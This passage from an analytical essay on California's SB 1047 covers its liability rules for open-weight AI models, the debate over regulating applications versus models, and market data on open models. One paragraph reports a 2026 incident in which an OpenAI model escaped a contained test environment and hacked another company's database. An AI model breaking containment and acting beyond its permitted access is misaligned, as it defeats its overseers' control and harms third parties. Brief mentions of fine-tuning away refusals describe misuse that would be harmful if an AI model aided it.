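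### Harms that did not count

SB 1047 dealt only with critical harms, and it excluded some disasters even when a model had played a part. The spring drafts had the broadest exclusion, counting a capability as hazardous only if it enabled a harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This test of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, was very favorable to open-weight developers.

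In June the privacy committee replaced this exclusion with a narrower one for harms enabled by information that was already public. Its analysis gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the bill because a person could have done the same with a knife. So the June amendments, which Wiener presented as reassurance for open-source developers, also removed one of their better defences.

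The bill's final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. It also excluded harms where the model did not materially contribute to the software that did the damage, and harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August version, explains that judges would often ask whether the criminal could have done the same thing without the developer's help.

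These exclusions would have mattered a lot in court. The public-information clause would have protected a developer whose model recited a dangerous recipe from a textbook in any public library. It would not have helped if the model carried out a cyberattack itself, because an attack is an action, not information. Nor would it have helped if a rival's covered model gave out the same secret, since covered models did not count as public sources. The developer would have had to argue that the criminal would have used the rival's model instead. That might have worked, but a company would rather not depend on it with half a billion dollars at stake.

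### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the state could enforce the safety duties that SB 1047 placed on developers. Victims could not sue under the bill, though they kept any rights they had under other laws. The final text let the attorney general seek fines, damages, legal costs and injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it).

The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for later violations at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. Damages had no such cap, and after a catastrophe they would far exceed the fines. The bill also allowed punitive damages, but only under a section of California's Civil Code that requires malice, oppression or fraud, so an honest mistake would not qualify.

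Open licences normally state that users take the software at their own risk, but SB 1047 would have voided any contract term waiving liability under the bill or shifting it to someone else in exchange for access to the model. Meta could have kept the usual disclaimer in its licence, but it would not have protected the company from the attorney general's claims under the bill.

The bill's defenders contradict one another about when the state could sue. Wiener wrote in a July letter that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety work and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, Wiener added that kind of limit in August at Anthropic's request, and before then the state could sue over careless practices before any harm occurred. *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that fines required a critical harm and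 that otherwise the state could seek only an injunction.

The official texts support Brookings about the bill in July and show that Wiener's "if and only if" was wrong. At the time of his letter, and in the version of 3 July, fines did not depend on harm of any kind. In principle, a developer that was late with its paperwork in 2026 could have owed a penalty even if no one had been harmed. A court could order a model deleted, however, only if the model had hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

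In August Wiener in effect swapped the two conditions, so that fines for developers' safety violations required actual harm or an imminent threat, while injunctions did not. Mowshowitz is therefore right about injunctions, and Brookings is wrong to state that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Both are wrong about how much harm a fine required. Death, bodily harm, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety could trigger a fine, and the harm did not have to be critical. The developer still had to have broken a duty concerned with catastrophic risk, and the violation had to have caused the harm. But a single death could have been enough, and no widely read defence of the bill among these three mentions this. The unsigned summary, which is rarely quoted, describes this section more accurately than any of them.

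The bill's text gave much less support to Y Combinator's warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse." The July text still included a penalty for perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, as Wiener replied, and a wrong prediction about a model is not a lie. After that clause was removed, the bill had no criminal penalties.

### A covered model in a stranger's hands

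If a company trained an open-weight successor to Llama with 800 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 1.44×10^26 operations. Training would cost about $144 million at Lee's price, so SB 1047 would cover the model. If the company then posted the weights, a stranger could fine-tune a copy on a billion tokens to remove its refusals and make it better at hacking. This would take about 4.8×10^21 operations and cost under $5,000, so the stranger would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations under the bill. He could then use the model to attack an electricity network and do $600 million of damage.

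The stranger has committed serious crimes. The company's liability depends on what it did before the release.

Suppose the company had hired outside experts to strip out the model's refusals and train it for hacking, as the stranger later did, and they found it little better than existing tools. The company kept the records, published its protocol and released the weights, but the stranger proved more skilled than the experts. The attorney general would struggle to show a violation, because the company took reasonable care and the risk looked reasonable on the evidence. The company would owe no fine or damages under SB 1047, even though its model made the catastrophe possible. Ng's warning that a builder might be liable for $500 million of damage done by somebody else omits this case.

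The case would go very differently if the company had tested only the version that refuses harmful requests. The final text required testing for the risks of later modifications, so the company would have broken a duty. The state would still have to prove that this failure caused the damage, presumably by showing that a proper test would have revealed the hacking ability and that a reasonable company would then have withheld the model. If the state succeeded, the company would face a fine of up to $14.4 million and a claim for damages that could run to hundreds of millions.

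If the tests had shown that a fine-tuned copy could bring down an electricity network, and the company had released the weights anyway, the release itself would have violated the ban on unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have gone to court without waiting for an attack, but an injunction would have achieved little because copies would already have been circulating. For open weights, the bill could therefore be effective only by making the company consider the risks carefully before release.

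In this last case, the bill does stop an open-weight release. If LeCun's "kill open source AI" meant that such models should be available regardless, he had read the bill correctly and disagreed with it. But he did not expect such models soon, and if he was right, Meta would have been in the first case.

### A drafting error over cheap fine-tunes

Taken literally, the final text did not count the stranger's $5,000 model as a derivative. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so a cheaper fine-tune did not qualify. The $5,000 model was also far below the threshold for a new covered model, and it did not fit the rest of the derivative definition, which covered unmodified copies, modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" and copies combined with other software. On this reading, the bill's duties over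 derivatives excluded nearly all fine-tuning done in practice.

The wording appears twice in the official enrolled text. It was already in the bill on 22 August but was not in the July version. Most likely, somebody added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a covered model, where it makes sense, and pasted the same phrase into the definition of a derivative, where it does the opposite of what the drafters must have wanted. The unsigned summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost, so supporters evidently did not think they had exempted cheap fine-tunes.

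A defence lawyer would have relied on this wording, but it probably would not have protected an open-weight developer from liability. The duty to test for the risks of later modifications did not depend on the definition of a derivative, and it expressly included fine-tuning. The ban on release covered a model that would "materially enable" a critical harm, and an original model that needs only $5,000 of extra training to become a weapon arguably does so. California courts can also depart from the literal words of a statute when following them would lead to absurd results. Still, if Newsom had not vetoed the bill, a developer deciding whether to release a $144 million model would have faced a law whose central definition for open weights appeared to be a mistake.

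### Whether the duties would have deterred releases

Lee's article, published in late July, remains the most careful version of the argument that LeCun made in a sentence. Lee accepted that Wiener had narrowed the bill and that some critics were attacking provisions that no longer existed. His main concern was derivatives. Meta probably can't stop other people from training away its models' refusals, he argued, so it might be unable to give the assurance about derivatives that the bill required. Perhaps the only safe way to comply was not to release the weights. He compared the requirement to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would turn a truck into a bomb. He added that large companies have cautious lawyers, who will plan for any plausible reading of a law that involves huge liability.

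The truck comparison overstates the bill's requirements. Even in July, a developer had to give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk and did not have to vouch for every customer. The August amendments weakened Lee's argument further by lowering the standard to reasonable care, changing "can" to "will" and removing fines where no one had been harmed. But Lee's main point remained valid, because the developer of a covered open-weight model still had to answer for its judgement about what strangers could do with the model, and would have to defend that judgement after a disaster, in a court that knew the outcome.

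Wiener's July letter did not really answer this argument. Y Combinator had complained that the kill switch and the safety evaluations together might amount to a ban on open source. Wiener addressed the kill switch, then pointed to an advisory council on open source and a seat for an open-source representative on the new board. He did not explain how a company could evaluate fine-tunes that did not exist yet. Lee quotes Mowshowitz's blunter answer: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Mowshowitz's position is consistent, but he assumes that companies would hold back only dangerous models. Lee worried that nervous lawyers would hold back safe ones too.

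Brookings and Wiener also replied that developers already faced this liability. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and it does not exempt AI companies. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue, and that the liability in his bill was "profoundly smaller and more narrow" because it was limited to one plaintiff, a few huge models and the worst outcomes. Brookings concludes that the bill mattered for open weights only where existing law did not already impose similar standards.

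That condition matters because it was unclear what existing law imposed. As of 2024, no court had decided whether a company that gives away a model is liable to people harmed by someone else's altered version. Such a company would argue that it had no duty to control strangers and that the criminal's deliberate act, rather than the release, caused the harm. Courts often accept such arguments, but not when the crime was easy to foresee. SB 1047 would have largely settled the question against the developer by writing into law a duty that covered derivatives. It would also have required the developer to publish a safety plan, keep test records and undergo yearly audits. The resulting documents could help a plaintiff show that the company had been careless, or help the company show that it had not.

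The bill also could not have reduced anyone's total liability. Its duties were expressly "cumulative" with those under other laws, so victims could have brought ordinary lawsuits alongside the attorney general's. Wiener was right that his bill created a narrower liability than negligence law does, but developers of covered models would have been subject to both.

Meta's behaviour still gives the argument from existing law some force. If ordinary negligence law already exposed the company to claims over what strangers did with Llama, Meta had been running that risk since 2023, and the vague threat of liability evidently did not deter it from releasing bigger models. Meta's lawyers could answer that no Llama model had yet been involved in a catastrophe, and that a law written specifically about catastrophes and enforced by the state's attorney general is harder to dismiss than a general principle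 that no court has applied to the company.

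## The argument for regulating applications and not model development

Better drafting could have fixed much of SB 1047 without winning LeCun over, because he objected to any law on the development of models. In 2024 he mostly asserted this principle. Andrew Ng defended it at more length, and so did Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the research company Answer.AI. At its strongest, their combined argument runs like this:

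1. A general-purpose model has far more uses than its maker can foresee.
2. The model harms nobody until somebody puts it to a harmful use.
3. The people who use or deploy the model know what they are doing with it, so they are best placed to prevent the harm.
4. Making the maker liable for other people's uses therefore suppresses good uses without stopping the bad ones.
5. So the law should regulate applications and leave the development of models alone.

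In written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, LeCun (2023) compared AI to the microprocessor, the personal computer and the internet. He wrote that such technologies have many uses, "some predictable and some less so", and that people use every such technology for both good and bad purposes.

Ng gave the best-known version of the argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as something built to meet particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology, and the blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs built with it are applications. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some bombs, but it would also prevent blenders and dialysis machines. Nobody can tell whether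 a blender is safe by examining its motor, so he would regulate the blender. He did not oppose all AI law, and in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* he said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, drew the line more precisely, between releasing a model and deploying one. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code, while deploying one means running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT, whether for the public or inside a company. Weights and code do nothing by themselves, and their output can't harm anyone until somebody connects it to a person or another machine. A deployed system can also have monitoring and human oversight, which a model alone can't. Howard wanted SB 1047 to cover deployed systems and not the release of models. He pointed out that the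 big closed companies deploy models but seldom release them, so a law on release would mainly affect open-weight developers.

### What a maker can foresee

Nobody can list everything that people will do with a language model. Component makers face a similar problem, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan noted in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts have been reluctant to hold them strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, when other companies build their sound components into defective products. One reason is that no manufacturer could insure against every product that might contain its part. The motor makers in Ng's analogy would therefore have a good defence in court, and Ramakrishnan thinks the concern about insurance arguably applies even more strongly to general-purpose models.

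But a maker can foresee a few terrible uses without foreseeing every use. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for misuse, including help with designing weapons, so they evidently thought this danger foreseeable. Testing a model can also reveal more than testing a motor. A motor does the same thing in a bomb as in a blender, whereas a model that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself has an ability that weaker models lack. Ramakrishnan sees no deep conceptual boundary between finding flaws in simple code, finding them in sophisticated code, and carrying out such an attack. But the three abilities carry very different risks, and releasing a model with the most dangerous one demands the most caution.

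The range of possible uses also makes it hard to regulate applications one by one. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian members of parliament that a single system could help discover drugs, help develop dangerous compounds and hack computers on its own, according to openparliament.ca. He thought liability rules designed for particular sectors would be hard to apply to such a system. A regulator of medical software, for example, would see only the hospital's use of it.

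### Whether all harm comes from use

Ng drew support from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The email looks like ordinary office correspondence. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They similarly argue that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

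This is a strong case against expecting a model to prevent misuse, but it supports Ng less than he suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also want experts to keep testing new models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outsiders should lead this testing because a developer is better off not finding out that its model makes a good weapon. SB 1047's compulsory tests and outside audits were a partial answer to the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers morally ought to bear some of the social costs of misuse, though they saw no legal tool for making them do so. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that blanket statements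 excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede it by allowing exceptions.

A model can now also do harm that no user asked for. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI had not released the model, and the test met no customer's needs, so under Ng's definition there was no application to regulate. Howard's definition fits this case better, because he counts running a model inside the company as deployment. He also accepts that a model connected to outside systems during its training has been deployed. But companies test their models throughout development, so a law on internal deployment would regulate much of an AI laboratory's development work.

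### Bengio's comparison with other products

In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied to the bill's critics that society doesn't let companies "grade their own homework" in pharmaceuticals, aerospace or food. Makers of hazardous products must meet safety rules before selling them, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

Ng has a good answer to some of these examples, because cars and electrical appliances are applications in his sense, and drug regulators approve a medicine for particular uses. Aerospace fits Bengio's argument better, because regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft. Congress regulated both the uses of steam power and the technology itself. AI Myths' *We can’t regulate AI* points out that Congress needed no understanding of steam engines to require fair railroad fares in 1887. But steamboat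 boilers had been exploding for decades by then, and in 1852 Congress had required inspectors to test the boilers.

Boilers and aircraft engines can fail without anyone misusing them, however, and SB 1047 was largely about misuse. Dangerous pathogens such as anthrax are a closer match. US law restricts who may hold anthrax because a single theft could be catastrophic, even though laboratories also use it to develop vaccines. Legislators do sometimes regulate useful things before anyone has misused them when the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, but they rarely do so for ordinary tools. Bengio's comparison shows that a law on models would have precedent, but not that models are dangerous enough to be treated like anthrax rather than like motors.

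### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Lawyers and economists often ask who could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost, a test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous. If the law makes that party pay for the accident, society gets the most safety for the money it spends.

The test often supports LeCun's side. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. The university can check the model against its own patients' records, whereas the developer would have to supervise every such project in the world. Ramakrishnan would hold the university responsible, and the developer only if it had reason to expect carelessness.

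Sometimes someone other than a model's maker or user can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of blocked websites against phishing, since these also catch messages that people write by hand. Citing the same economic principle, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This works when a company runs the model for its customers, but not when a criminal downloads the weights and runs them at home, because the criminal is then the host.

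That criminal is the hardest case for the claim that users are best placed to prevent harm. He could prevent it by not attacking anyone, so the test, applied mechanically, would put all the liability on him. But liability changes behaviour only if the person fears it and can pay. If he owns $50,000 and does $600 million of damage, a court can take at most $50,000 from him, and the victims bear the rest. Prison deters many people who have no money, but it won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives in a country that protects him. The test should therefore be limited to people and companies the law can influence. Among them, the one able to prevent the harm at the least expense may be the developer, but it could also be the power company with the weak password.

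A developer's liability is also harder to insure when users cause harm on purpose. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* defends making manufacturers answer for misuse of their products, and suggests that a car maker liable for accidents would become its customers' insurer. A commenter objected that no insurance company covers damage that a driver causes on purpose. The objection suggests limiting the developer's duty to reasonable precautions, since an open-ended guarantee against criminals would be very hard to price, but it doesn't show that the developer should have no duty at all.

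### Giving up control by releasing the weights

An open-weight developer cannot control what others do with its model because it gave up that control when it released the weights. If being unable to intervene were a complete excuse, a company could escape responsibility by releasing its weights.

*In Support of SB 1047*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote after two years at OpenAI, describes a hypothetical company whose own tests show that its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse and then publishes the weights. A second person uses a day of computing to remove the refusals and posts the result, and a third uses it to kill ten million people. Only the third meant to kill, but Aaronson thinks the other two are guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that if liability stops the company from publishing the weights,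 the law is working as intended.

Few people would defend the company in this story, because it knew what its model could do. Cases are more difficult when the tests find nothing. Nick Moran, a commenter on Aaronson's post, did not object to testing models for attacks on the power grid, but he shared the Assembly committee's doubt that a developer could guard against every later modification.

American courts have generally been reluctant to hold shops liable for selling guns and cars to adults who later misuse them, because these are ordinary, accepted sales. But in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft and criminal misuse. Ramakrishnan cites that case when discussing what a developer owes the public if its model weights might be stolen. If a company must take care to keep a dangerous model from thieves, it would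 be odd to let it release the same model to everyone without taking any.

But developer control also has drawbacks. Howard describes Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model that repeated the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and on the detention of Uyghurs. Someone fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version answered frankly. The developer could have prevented this if it had kept control of the model. So the loss of control that frightens Aaronson is also much of what LeCun values in open weights, and a law that treats it only as a danger will undervalue open models.

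### What liability does to good uses

Howard illustrated the fear of over-deterrence in his submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, by comparing a model to a word processor or a web browser. He wrote that if the makers of such tools were held responsible for how people used them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued about an early draft of the bill that the freedom to build on open models is worth little if nobody can release them.

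Ramakrishnan accepts much of this. A company that gives something useful away collects only a small part of the benefit. If it must pay for all the harm, it will give away too little. He thinks this probably happened with vaccines, where the threat of lawsuits drove some products off the market. Open weights are an extreme case, since the developer charges nothing for them.

For this reason he rejects strict liability for AI developers and defends negligence, under which a court can count the benefits of a release in its favour and a judge can dismiss weak claims early. No version of SB 1047 imposed strict liability, but Ng's imaginary law does, because it makes the manufacturer pay whenever "anyone uses a motor in a harmful way".

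Ng's second argument does apply to negligence. In his later letter he worried that a jury might decide years afterwards that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable, even if the developer had sincerely thought otherwise. Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can make even negligence law deter too much. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* says that software developers have little experience of negligence law, because they usually disclaim liability in the contracts their customers accept, and that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a programmer owes. But those disclaimers can't bind the victims of a cyberattack, who never agreed to them.

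Legal scholars disagree mostly about how strict developers' liability should be. Gabriel Weil favours strict liability, partly because victims may be unable to prove that a skipped test would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement of proof when the carelessness is clear. He cites Ng as appearing to think that developers of base models should have no liability for misuse, and calls that position indefensible in law and policy. But he doesn't say how far their liability should go, and he thinks courts may need to limit it carefully. His article is therefore a strong argument against a complete exemption but a much weaker one against a narrow duty.

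He also finds a gap that concerns open weights in particular. Some courts have begun to treat software as a product, which would subject it to the special rules on defective products. Negligence law would cover a company that released weights whatever its motive, but the product rules apply only to commercial sale or distribution. They might cover a company that released weights to gain a business advantage, but almost certainly not one that had no commercial motive.

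Liability does little to stop bad uses if a criminal can download an equally good model from somebody else. Howard noted in June 2024 that the strongest open models besides Llama were Chinese, and a California law would not have removed them from the internet. This weakens the case for restricting a model that only matches what is already available, but it applies much less to the first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability.

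### LeCun's view of AI capabilities as a premise

LeCun's argument depends heavily on his low opinion of current AI. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that AI had less capacity to learn than a cat and that calls to regulate it were premature, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI guy* mocked this as a plea that AI was not impressive enough to deserve new laws. The reasoning is sound if the premise is true. If a model gives a criminal little help, he must still do most of the work himself, so the police and the power company have many chances to stop him, and the developer can prevent very little by withholding the weights.

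Whether an open model should be released depends heavily on the worst harm it could do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that withholding the model would deprive the public of $1 billion in benefits. If the worst it could do was help someone cause $600 million of damage once, releasing it would be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. Now suppose it could help start a pandemic that kills ten million people. At $10 million a life, close to the figures that US agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion, and releasing the model would do more expected harm than good if it raised the chance of such a pandemic by more than one in 100,000. Anyone who wants the law to stay out of such releases has to believe, as LeCun evidently did, that the added chance is smaller than that.

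But his comparison with a cat concerns general intelligence, and a model can be dangerous with only one harmful skill. Even if LeCun is right that language models learn badly and understand little of the physical world, a model could still be excellent at breaking into computers. By 2026 that was more or less the situation. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including in every major operating system. He also cites OpenAI's report in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Neither company had released the weights, and how much open models add to such risks is a separate, technical question. Still, LeCun's premise no longer supports the conclusion he drew from it in 2023.

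In September 2024, days before the veto, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that ordinary liability law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He changed his mind in 2026, writing that those capabilities were now emerging and calling for rules that apply before any harm occurs. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, since no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a company already facing ruin may be tempted to take large risks. The fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers.

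More capable AI strengthens the case against open weights only up to a point. Once many models can find software flaws, another open-weight model may help defenders more than attackers, as Ramakrishnan also argues. Restrictions make the most sense for the few models at the frontier, and less for those that follow. "Premature" was an odd word for LeCun to use, because it implies that regulating the technology would be right once AI is more capable, whereas his stated preference for regulating applications has no time limit.

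### Whether the law can separate models from applications

The European Union first tried something close to LeCun's approach, though he was sceptical of that draft too. Its 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, banning a few uses and setting rules for risky ones such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT was released, legislators added rules for the models themselves, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose by which to classify it.

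Supporters of regulating applications rather than technology objected to the new rules. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral AI, said that nobody regulates the programming language C even though some people write malware in it (quoted in Willison 2023). France and Germany resisted the rules in November 2023. Ng backed the two countries in *Keep Open Source Free*, where he wrote that he and LeCun both drew the line between technology and applications.

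The final Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both applications and models. Companies that use AI in hiring or credit scoring have duties specific to that use. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them, although open-weight developers can be exempt from some of these requirements. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it and reduce that risk, whether or not the weights are open. Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold, though it was well below the one in SB 1047.

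Legislators can write separate rules for models and applications, but the Act also shows why they might want both. A bank can't check a credit-scoring system properly if the developer tells it nothing about the model inside, so even a law on applications may need to put some duties on developers. Howard's proposal for SB 1047 didn't fully separate the two either. It would have regulated deployed systems, but only those whose models had taken more than a set amount of computing to train. Ramakrishnan thinks the effectiveness of the European rules on models is still unclear.

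### Which disagreements need evidence

The strongest version of LeCun's principle fails on logic alone. Several people can be to blame for one injury, so the fact that a user did the harm doesn't show that the maker had no duty. A developer's lack of control over a model after release also doesn't excuse a careless decision to release it. Bengio's comparison is just as weak logically, because the existence of safety rules for aircraft doesn't show that any particular rule for AI is worth its cost.

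This leaves the narrower claim that duties on developers would do more harm than good in practice. That depends on how well tests before release predict what outside users will get a model to do, how much a new model adds to what available models can already do, whether company lawyers would block harmless releases, and how quickly dangerous abilities appear. Newsom complained in his veto message that the bill was not based on evidence about this last point, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The California State Assembly later quoted that passage in its analysis of a successor bill. Newsom thus vetoed the bill without accepting LeCun's view that it was too early to regulate.

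## What market evidence shows about start-ups, universities and incumbents

LeCun's most concrete forecast about SB 1047 was that Meta would be fine and AI start-ups would die. A law can favour large companies by imposing compliance costs that they can absorb more easily than small ones can, or by leading them to stop giving away something that small companies need. LeCun was worried that start-ups would lose the free models. Wiener's office replied that the bill created no new obligations for start-ups, but this addresses only the concern about compliance costs.

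### The cost of compliance

Andreessen Horowitz pressed the compliance argument hardest. The firm calls start-ups "little tech" and presents itself as their voice. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that large companies had large legal teams to deal with its definitions while start-ups and academics did not. Midha was a partner at the firm, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

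In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that even early-stage start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But a start-up's funding also pays for staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers. The bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model, and only if the training took more than 10^26 operations. The firm also pointed out that three models had already passed the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations. These were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. None was a fine-tune of a covered model or came from a small company.

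The firm and Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, both expected technical progress to bring smaller companies under the law. But as the journalist Timothy B. Lee had noted, once the bill set a minimum cost in dollars, cheaper computing made smaller companies less likely to be covered. A start-up would have come under the law only by spending more.

A few start-ups do spend that much, and yearly audits would burden a company with fifty employees more than Google. So a handful of very well-funded start-ups, including some that Andreessen Horowitz might back, would have faced a real direct cost, while the rest would have faced almost none.

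The firm also warned, correctly, that a court could order a developer to shut down a covered model, cutting off start-ups that rely on it. But the start-ups at risk would mostly be customers of closed models, since downloaded copies of open models would keep working.

### How much companies use open models

Engine explained the indirect loss better than LeCun did. Open models spare start-ups the most expensive part of development, so they can spend their money on their own products, often by fine-tuning. Engine therefore wasn't reassured that the bill covered only a handful of developers, since those developers' incentives affect everyone downstream.

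This loss would be serious only if start-ups relied heavily on open models, the bill covered those models, their developers responded by withholding them, and nothing else replaced them. Market data can provide some evidence on all of these conditions except the developers' response.

Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models and charges by the token. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) both measured which models its customers use. Midha, a co-author of *State of AI*, had campaigned against SB 1047. The investor Tunguz published a more recent snapshot on his blog. Separately, the Linux Foundation surveyed organisations for a study that Meta commissioned, and Meta reported the results in *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst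 for Economic Growth* (2025).

| Source | What it measured | Open models' share | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Tokens on OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | About 20% | Two academics, one of them also the Linux Foundation's chief economist |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 | About a third | OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz |
| Tunguz | Tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% | An investor |
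| Meta | Organisations that use AI, 2025 | 89% use some open-source AI | Meta paid for it |

The 89% figure is much higher than the others because it includes any company that uses open-source AI at all, even if it does most of its work on ChatGPT. The OpenRouter figures are a better guide to how much people rely on open models, but OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. Its customers like to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than most to use free ones. The figures also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, which is a major reason to use open weights.

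None of these figures covers start-ups separately. Meta's study comes closest, finding that small businesses adopt open-source AI at a higher rate than large ones, but Meta had an obvious interest in that result. Still, open models clearly matter to many companies, and their share on OpenRouter rose steeply after LeCun's warning. Lambert and Xu (2026) go further in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, calling open models the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI for start-ups, universities and businesses. That overlooks Google, which also competes with both. In 2025, most of OpenRouter's traffic still went to closed models, even though its customers could have switched in minutes.

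### What open models are worth

The main attraction of open models is their lower price. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost six times as much on average, while new open models reached about 90% of their performance and usually caught up within months. At six times the price, closed models' 80% share of tokens works out to 96% of spending, which matches their share of OpenRouter's revenue. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio closer to eight. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares what models cost to run on a test of hard science questions. Open models gave the best value at low and medium prices, but closed ones got the fewest questions wrong, so a start-up that needs the best model available still has to pay for a closed one.

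Nagle and Yue estimate that open models could save users another $24.8 billion a year. They looked for cases in which customers had chosen a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. Switching to the open model would have saved roughly 70% of what customers spent, and Nagle and Yue applied that rate to a market of $35.1 billion. They add that customers may have good reasons for their choice, such as the cost of switching or distrust of foreign models.

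This number is easy to misuse in the debate over SB 1047 because it measures savings that people were not making, which a law can't take away. A less well-known calculation in the same paper is much closer to LeCun's fear. If everyone who was using open models had to switch to closed ones, they would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. The upper figure is under 4% of the smallest of the paper's three estimates of the market.

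But that calculation excludes much of what LeCun cared about, including the benefits to research and fine-tuned models, which Engine thought start-ups needed most. It also can't measure how much free models push down other developers' prices. According to Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and Mozilla attributes most of the fall to open-weight releases. Mozilla promotes open source, and better chips and competition among the closed developers must explain some of the fall. Still, if Mozilla is even partly right, open models save money even for start-ups that don't use them.

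The loss would also affect some start-ups more than others. A start-up that buys its AI through OpenRouter would pay more, while one whose entire product is a fine-tuned open model might well close. Nobody seems to have counted how many start-ups are in that position. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concedes that there are few studies of how open-weight models affect the economy. The existing estimates suggest real harm to start-ups, but they don't come close to showing that start-ups "will just die".

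### Which open models the bill would have covered

Most downloads of open language models are of models far too small for SB 1047 to cover. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three-quarters of all downloads. By the usual formula for training compute, a developer would have to train a model of 10 billion weights on nearly 1,700 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times the number of tokens Meta used for its largest Llama model of 2024.

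Some much bigger models were exempt too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the most popular large open models of 2025. Its V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

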